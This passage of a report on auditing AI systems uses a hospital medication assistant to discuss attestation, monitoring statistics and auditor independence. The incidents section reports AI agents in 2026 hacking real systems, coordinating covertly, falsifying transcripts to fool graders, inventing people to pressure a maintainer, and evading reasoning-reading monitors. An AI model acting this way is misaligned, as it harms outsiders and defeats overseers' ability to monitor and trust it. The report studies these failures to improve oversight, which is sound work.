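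6. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the request, the answer and the score. The hospital's software checks the signature with the chip vendor's public key and looks up the audit in the log.

An optional step weakens this chain. The maker can have an enclave compress the model, submit the compressed version for testing, and deploy the original. The signed statements show that the compressed version came from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues treat its test results as a valid approximation of the original's. That approximation is too loose for a limit of 1 in 1,000. In their prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test and the original 58.9%, although the two setups also differed in other ways. The hospital should insist that the model in use has the same hash as the model tested.

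The prototype was also slow because its enclaves couldn't use graphics processors. A small Llama model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It also cost about 48 times as much to run, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, according to the paper's price table. The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches its figures for a standard processor without an enclave. If a session takes 5,000 tokens, running the hospital's 2,995 sessions in an enclave would cost about $870 and keep one machine busy for 94 days.

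Newer chips have removed most of this slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models with the protection on and off. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% to 3% of its speed, though the loss could reach 30% to 40% with poorly configured software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself. But Cai and colleagues had also found a loss of about 3% on an older chip serving many users at once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (March 2026) still called it impractical to run large models entirely inside secure hardware, which these measurements contradict.

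### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can also link a model to a score, using mathematics alone. The maker publishes a commitment to the weights, a value that keeps them hidden but prevents the maker from changing them later. The maker then runs the test and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

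Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. At that speed, proving 2,995 predictions would take 85 days, and a language model makes a prediction for every token it writes. Methods have since improved, but the models they cover are still much smaller than the largest ones. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), a paper on proofs about training, covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, and even for these it estimates the proving time by adding up the times of separate operations. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" and treats secure hardware as the efficient alternative. The maker does not have to repeat all of the work for each audit, because it can reuse the commitment to its weights.

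### What an attestation leaves open

An attestation shows which test ran on which model, but its signature is just as valid if the test is badly designed. In the hospital's case, the signature would cover only part of the test, because a pharmacist has to review the flagged sessions outside the enclave. The enclave would have to release those sessions along with the score, and the auditor would have to sign the pharmacist's verdicts separately.

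Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of this hardware, including in two papers from September 2026. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that can forge attestations on AMD's secure processors. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged them on Intel's with a small, cheap device fitted to the server's memory. Chip manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, as *πCreds* (2026) notes. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because the model's developer, whose claim the auditor is checking, may control the server. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' chips, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. But a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the weights or the test questions.

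An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a network connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none stopped an attacker from showing the user a legitimate server's attestation while sending the user's data to another machine.

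The enclave also protects only what runs inside it. The medication assistant reads records, looks up drugs and places orders in systems outside it. A signed log can include each request the assistant sent and each reply it received, but it can't show that the drug database was correct or that the ordering system carried out the order. If an update to the ordering system turned "hold" into "cancel", the assistant would cancel drugs that nurses had asked it to hold, without any change to the assistant's hash.

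### What the hospital should fingerprint

The hospital's contract should therefore cover the whole installation. A reasonable list would be:

| Component | What to record | What voids the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weights as installed | Any change, including compression |
| Prompt and tool descriptions | Hash of the exact text | Any change of wording |
| Settings | Temperature, token limits, reasoning level | Any change |
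| Safeguards | Hash of each filter; rules for the pharmacist alert | Removing or loosening one |
| Routing | List of permitted builds; log of which one served each session | Any session served by an unlisted build |
| Ordering and records systems | Version numbers; actions the assistant may take | A new tool or permission, or a change in what a command does |
| Drug database | Supplier, version and date | A new supplier or format |
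| Servers | Chip type and serving software | A failed fingerprint check after a change |

If the list were enforced strictly and the maker rewrote the prompt every two weeks, the hospital would need 26 full tests a year. At 500 hours each, they would take 13,000 hours of pharmacists' time. A check of 300 sessions after each change would take a tenth of the work, but even with no failures it would only show that the failure rate is below about 1%, ten times the limit. The maker would do better to save up its changes and release them together once or twice a year. The contract could also approve some changes in advance, such as routine updates to the drug database, as regulators do for medical devices.

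Urgent repairs can't wait for the next release. If the maker discovers that the assistant misreads a certain kind of dose, the hospital has to either keep the tested build, which has a known fault, or install a repaired one that nobody has tested. It should usually install the repair, tell its staff that the advertised failure rate no longer applies, and have pharmacists check more of the assistant's orders until the repaired build has been tested.

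## What incidents and monitoring in use reveal

When a model fails after its developer has tested it, the failure is also evidence about the tests. Three investigations in 2026 are especially informative because the investigators could read most of what the models did, including the reasoning the models wrote before acting. In each case, models taking a cybersecurity test went outside it and attacked real systems or people.

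The largest case began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the safety group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

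Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

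### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic had audited its models before release, and its safety reports had described milder forms of the same behaviour. In its September assessment, Anthropic concedes that the audits gave no warning of anything so serious. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real, so more runs of the existing tests wouldn't have helped.

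UK AISI had given its agents internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it was slow to reconsider as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training might not need that instruction.

Test results for OpenAI's products would not have covered most of the agents, because about 95% ran on a prototype that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company never intended to release. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so its records contained earlier signs, whether or not anyone had read them.

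Tasks that the models couldn't complete, or believed they couldn't, contributed to all three cases. In OpenAI's exercise, an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given one of these. One of Anthropic's models accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a configuration fault kept the session running. UK AISI's instructions led some agents to conclude wrongly that there was no permitted solution, although other agents misbehaved even when they had one.

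The maker of the medication assistant should therefore test what it does when it can't finish a job because a drug is out of stock, a record is locked or the ordering system keeps rejecting a dose. Test scripts based on last year's completed orders would include few such sessions. The three incidents don't show how often ordinary products fail, because the testers had instructed the models to hack something and had switched off filters that released products normally have.

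### What the records could establish

METR's team had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted gaps, OpenAI added transcripts chosen simply for mentioning the board.

To check whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Even if all 100 messages had matched, a sample of that size would only put the share above 97% at 95% confidence. The hospital's auditor could likewise pick 100 orders at random from the pharmacy system and look for the session behind each.

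The agents had also tampered with some of the records. They believed a grader would read their transcripts, so they found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All were small trials, but METR couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. An auditor should therefore compare the assistant's transcripts with logs kept on a system the assistant can't alter.

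Three people couldn't read all of these transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. Sol often adopted the agents' point of view, and in one case its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR says it can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled it.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly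 to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. This is a good reason to want investigators whose access doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The search left out a batch containing a fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic found the batch only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents shows only, with 95% confidence, that the scan catches at least 47% of incidents like them.

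The other mistake was about motive. In July, Anthropic wrote that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model received during its intrusion, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the intrusion, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

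### Replaying an incident

A transcript shows what a model did but not what would have stopped it. To find out, investigators have to change one fact and rerun the model from the same point. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and said even its own researchers could no longer use it. UK AISI still had access to Mythos 5, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the July attack on the software project (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

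During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces an agent's history. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so the replay couldn't harm anyone. With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, which puts the true rate above 88% at 95% confidence. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

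The researchers also paused the model and asked it about the attack. With about four or more additions, it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when the task resumed. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking the medication assistant what it would do if a nurse told it to hold a drug, because it could answer correctly every time and still order the drug on the ward.

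Anthropic's replays of its own Mythos 5 incident seem to contradict this result. Stronger hints that the internet was real again made little difference, but when the model was told explicitly that the target was live, not a replica, it never uploaded its malicious package by the original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

The two incidents differed in many ways, but the position of the warning may explain part of the contradiction. UK AISI's additions were inside a long summary, whereas Anthropic's explicit statement came at the start of the latest result the model had received. Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. If other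 models behave this way, a test that gives an instruction and checks only the next action will overstate how well they obey during a long session. Some of the hospital's test scripts should put a nurse's instruction many steps before the order it concerns.

Neither group could explain why Mythos 5 behaves like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded reasoning that allowed it to finish tasks, but they had no access to the training details. Anthropic had access but found no single cause.

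It is also unclear how much newer models have improved. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Anthropic's newer models were more likely to recognise alignment tests, which could account for some of the drop.

### Estimating a failure rate from monitoring

Calculating a failure rate requires counting sessions as well as failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives both for Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents used, so the true uncertainty is larger.

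The choice of sessions to count can matter even more. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. That is a rate of about 4 in 100,000 across the 141,000 transcripts in its first search, but about 1 in 80 million across the 481 million in its second. The second rate is over 3,000 times lower because the second search included hundreds of millions of transcripts with no sign of internet access.

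Suppose the hospital's automated monitor scans 40,000 sessions over six months, and pharmacists confirm one kind of failure in 12 of the sessions it flagged. If the monitor catches 60% of such failures, there were probably about 12/0.6, or 20, in total. The estimated failure rate is 20/40,000, or 0.05%, which is half the hospital's limit of 0.1%.

Because 12 is a small number, chance could have affected it considerably. The 95% interval for the expected number of confirmed failures is about 6.2 to 21, or a failure rate between 0.026% and 0.087%. To confirm the maker's claim, the auditor needs only an upper bound, which is about 19.4 confirmed failures, or a rate of 0.081%. The assistant therefore meets the limit at 95% confidence if the monitor's catch rate is 60%. The table shows the results for other catch rates.

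| Share of failures the monitor catches | Estimated failures | Estimated failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 60% | 20 | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| 49% | 24 | 0.06% | 0.10% |
| 30% | 40 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 10% | 120 | 0.30% | 0.49% |

If the monitor catches fewer than about 49% of failures, the same 12 cases no longer confirm the claim.

An auditor can estimate the catch rate by giving the monitor sessions with known failures. If the monitor catches 30 of 50 failures, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could be as low as 45%. If the auditor splits the 5% error allowance equally between the catch rate and the count of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.12%, which is over the limit. If the monitor catches 120 of 200, also 60%, the bound is 0.099%, just under the limit.

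Monitors, like the graders discussed earlier, have to be tested on known failures that resemble the real ones. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its three main incidents. The monitors that read the model's reasoning would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 intrusion, the most worrying of the three, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A hospital monitor that relies on the assistant's account of a session has the same weakness.

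A second source of reports can help estimate how many failures a monitor misses. If nurses independently report ten failures and the monitor has flagged six of them, its catch rate is about 60%. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease they have missed. It assumes that the two sources miss different cases. If nurses and the monitor both tend to miss the same subtle failures, the estimated catch rate will be too high and the estimated failure rate too low.

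Pharmacists could avoid this assumption by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, but they might find no failures even after 500 hours of reading, as much as the zero-failure test requires. If the monitor has missed eight failures, a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions will include none of them about 54% of the time.

The mix of the 40,000 sessions also needs checking. Suppose that in 25,000 of them, staff only looked something up and gave the assistant no task. All of the estimated 20 failures would then have occurred in the other 15,000 sessions, a rate of 0.13%. The claim covers the mix of sessions in last year's records, so if look-ups were a smaller share of those sessions, the 0.05% figure is too low.

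### Who may read the sessions

For any of these estimates, someone has to read sessions that contain confidential information. Hospitals can't freely give patients' records to the model's maker, and banks can't freely share customers' transactions. Removing names and other details protects people but can remove the evidence. For example, a pharmacist who doesn't know the patient's weight or kidney function may be unable to tell whether a dose was wrong.

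UK AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Järviniemi and colleagues based all their results on the unredacted versions. A hospital could similarly let a few of its own pharmacists and the auditor read unredacted transcripts.

An automated monitor also reads the sessions, so where it runs matters. After the July break-in, Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 events with an open model on its own servers, which kept the stolen credentials in-house, according to the research firm Forrester. It had first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attackers' commands. A hospital could also run its monitor locally and send the maker only the number of sessions and the confirmed failures.

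If some wards don't allow anyone to read their sessions, the estimate applies only to the others. This could hide a serious problem if the excluded wards include intensive care, where complicated sessions are most common.

### What incident reports cannot show

Where nobody monitors sessions systematically, a regulator has to rely on incident reports. The number of reports depends on how often staff notice and report failures, as well as on how often failures happen. Suppose a hospital group uses an assistant in a million sessions a year, and it fails in 1,000 of them. If staff notice a tenth of those failures and report a tenth of the ones they notice, the regulator receives 10 reports. A second group with the same number of sessions has only 100 failures, but its staff notice half of them and report half of the ones they notice, so it files 25 reports and looks less safe than the first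 group.

The timing of reports can also make incidents look like a sudden outbreak. OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed incidents between 21 July and 4 August 2026, partly because people had started to look for them. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing old transcripts, and the fourth dated from January.

Some incidents are discovered only because they leave an unusual trace. UK AISI's agents had been misbehaving for about three days when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

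A missed dose sets off no such alarm. If the assistant wrongly cancels a drug and the patient gets worse, staff may blame the illness, and an account that omits the cancellation gives them no reason to look further. Incident reports therefore test the second half of the maker's claim, about misreporting, less well than the first.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies. Legal reporting deadlines help only if the law covers the event. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a US bill that would require reports of certain serious events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". All three of the 2026 cases began in tests,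 so the bill would apparently not cover them.

Incident reports can disprove a claim that an AI model meets its safety limit. If pharmacists confirmed 60 failures in a hospital assistant's 40,000 sessions, the failure rate would be at least 0.15%, and any failures they missed would raise it. But a small number of reports can't confirm that the assistant meets its limit unless someone has measured how many failures go unnoticed or unreported.

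## How audits have performed in practice

An independent auditor could measure what incident reports miss, but auditors can write false reports, through carelessness or to keep a client. Someone has to repeat their measurements to find out how often this happens, and few audit systems arrange for that. A group of economists repeated the measurements for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

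### A trial of pollution auditors

Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Under the usual system, a factory hires a private firm, which visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports the results to the state regulator. The rules required audit teams to include qualified engineers and chemists, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify firms that filed false reports. Despite these rules, factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the samples.

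*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system, in which they assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors, judged by these back-checks, earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

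Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked factories under the usual system, whose auditors weren't expecting the checks. The table shows how many pollution readings were within the legal limit.

| System | According to auditors | According to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Under the usual system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne dust were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks were. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

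Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations when the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Factories under the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

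Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. But auditors' readings jumped when they began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

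### How far the trial carries over to AI

An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Gujarat already had rules on auditors' qualifications, rotation and disqualification, but they achieved little while nobody checked the auditors' readings. A regulator of AI audits that relied only on a list of certified firms could expect the same problem.

Back-checks are harder to apply to AI because failures are so rare. In Gujarat, over 40% of true readings broke the limit, so a few back-checks were enough to expose a dishonest auditor. Suppose the medication assistant fails at twice the hospital's limit, producing about six failures in the 2,995 test sessions, and the auditor omits all six from the report. A second pharmacist who rereads a random fifth of the sessions, which takes about 100 hours, has a 74% chance of finding at least one of them. If the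 auditor hid only one failure, the chance is 20%.

A regulator could get more from the same effort by secretly placing, say, 20 sessions with known failures among those an auditor reads. It could then base part of the auditor's fee on how many of the 20 the auditor reported, with a deduction for false alarms. This would reward accuracy, as in Gujarat, and also measure the share of failures the auditor catches. The method works for counting failures but less well for open-ended searches for hidden faults, where the regulator would need copies of the model with deliberately planted faults.

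Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial, far more than can examine an advanced AI model. Auditors of AI may also need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn about a client, as when an accountant has to learn its books.

A regulator with many AI audit reports could also look for suspicious patterns in the number of sessions excluded as faulty. This would be more useful than looking for results that cluster just inside a limit, because honest auditors who follow the zero-failure rule will all report an upper bound almost exactly at the limit.

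### Audits that the law requires

New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8, a common warning level in US discrimination cases. The law requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

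For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these audit summaries on the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 summaries and 13 of the notices that employers must give to job applicants. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a summary might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool only assists a human decision and so falls outside the law. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results may also have found reasons not to publish.

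The city relied largely on complaints to find violations, although applicants rarely know that software has rejected them. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of this enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. This suggests that a regulator's checks need outside testing as much as an auditor's do.

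A law like New York's, if applied to hospitals, would let each hospital decide whether its medication assistant "makes decisions". A regulator could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring every hospital to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it doesn't need one.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less to the company's discretion. The European Commission designates the largest online platforms and search engines, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels described earlier, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company must publish what it has done about the auditor's recommendations or explain why it hasn't followed them.

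The act also lets auditors give no opinion on a duty they couldn't audit, provided they explain why. In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors used this option for duties that the Commission was already investigating. Their caution is understandable, since an opinion could conflict with the Commission's decision or influence it. But readers probably wanted an opinion on these duties most, and the Commission's findings would later have shown whether the auditors were right.

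The auditors also had to decide what compliance meant. For example, the act requires platforms to assess the risks they create "diligently" without saying how much work that takes. Two competent auditors could disagree about the same platform, and a back-check could not show that either was wrong. The hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 is much easier to audit to a standard of reasonable assurance.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

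METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, although no law required these reviews. In the reports, Anthropic argues that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe is very low. METR assesses the argument mostly by reading evidence and asking questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make a model's reasoning look harmless even when its aims are harmful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked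 again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had managed only one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. METR has published the list of assumptions but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

Anthropic again gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR judged the five redactions in the public version reasonable. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but disputed several steps in the argument. In particular, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests, partly because the model might have recognised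 them as tests. Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see what its criticism changed.

METR's third review was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "<50%", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. Five initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response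 as a negative one.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk is very low, but METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have that evidence from public use.

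These reviews show that an outsider with access to confidential material can find misstatements that the public couldn't. No second reviewer has repeated METR's work, so it is unknown how many misstatements METR missed. METR also depended on Anthropic for most of the evidence, including the survey details that exposed the miscount.

Anthropic checked each review for confidential information before release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It requested no changes to the first review or the third, and METR reworded one minor point in the second. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both 2026 reviews. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide, but Anthropic could still have kept the findings secret. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

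METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. The companies could decide which confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary.

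An outside review also finds problems only in the areas it covers. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models to improve them. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have shown what the filters missed. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own risk report. METR's third review did not cover the sections on biological and chemical weapons.

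Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not done so for the August 2026 report (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). If the trust ordered a review, the decision to hold one would at least not be made by the managers whose work was being examined.

### Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. They propose standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, disclosure of all financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations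 that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing.

Leading AI companies promised in the September 2026 White House accord to hire outside assessors, but the accord leaves most of these questions open. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business and keep out some competitors.

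For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved in New York City's audits of automated hiring tools and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about who can audit. A firm can't audit a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. But the platform still chooses and pays the firm, as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors.

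*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, argues that good auditors need protection from cheaper competitors who cut corners. This argument suits an established firm, but the Gujarat case shows that the danger is real. When a factory wants only a favourable report, an auditor who takes no samples can charge less than one who does. A regulator could therefore ask for the hours worked and the fee along with each AI audit report. For example, reading 2,995 sessions at ten minutes each takes about 500 hours, so an auditor who charged for 50 hours of pharmacists' time can't have read them all at that pace.

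Separating payment from the choice of auditor would be a stronger reform. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them with money raised for the trial. Alternatively, the hospital could hire the auditor. The hospital has more reason than the maker to want the truth before it buys the assistant, but less reason afterwards, because a bad report would also embarrass the managers who chose the assistant. Several hospitals could share the cost and appoint an auditor before any of them buys.

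Someone also has to check the auditors. In the US, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of listed companies under a non-profit overseer, the PCAOB, which decides who may perform audits, investigates them and can impose fines. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that would follow government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Gujarat's regulator could also withdraw accreditation but lacked reliable evidence of which reports were false, so an overseer of AI auditors would need the money and access to repeat some of their tests. It could start with planted failures, which cost much less than a second full audit.

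The shortage of experts limits all of these plans. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments and that there are no technical standards for them. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) concludes that developers should use outside assessors selectively, where outside testing is likely to reveal the most, and to supplement internal testing, not replace it. For example, an assessor might repeat only the tests whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold.

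Rechecking results that fall just under a limit is a sensible use of scarce experts. But if the developer chooses which results to recheck, a result well under the limit may never be rechecked, even if the test was faulty. The overseer or the auditor should make that choice and include some results at random. The Forum also counts it as third-party assessment when outside specialists design tests for a developer to use internally. That work can improve the tests, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as an audit, because the specialists would be judging their own designs.

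A developer's own internal auditors can do some of the work that outsiders can't. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is designed to have unrestricted access to the company's information. The paper distinguishes audits of the model from audits of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, and audits of how the company makes decisions. Audits of a model go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack change quickly. An internal team with access to every platform could have checked, without any special knowledge of AI, whether Anthropic's filters were running on the contractors' conversations.

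Internal auditors still depend on their employer for their salaries and careers, even if they report to the board. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in outside specialists and controls how much confidential material each one sees. The maker of the medication assistant could use such a team to check its filters and logs every month. The hospital's auditor could then read the team's reports, including any that the maker's managers disputed, and choose some of the checks to repeat.

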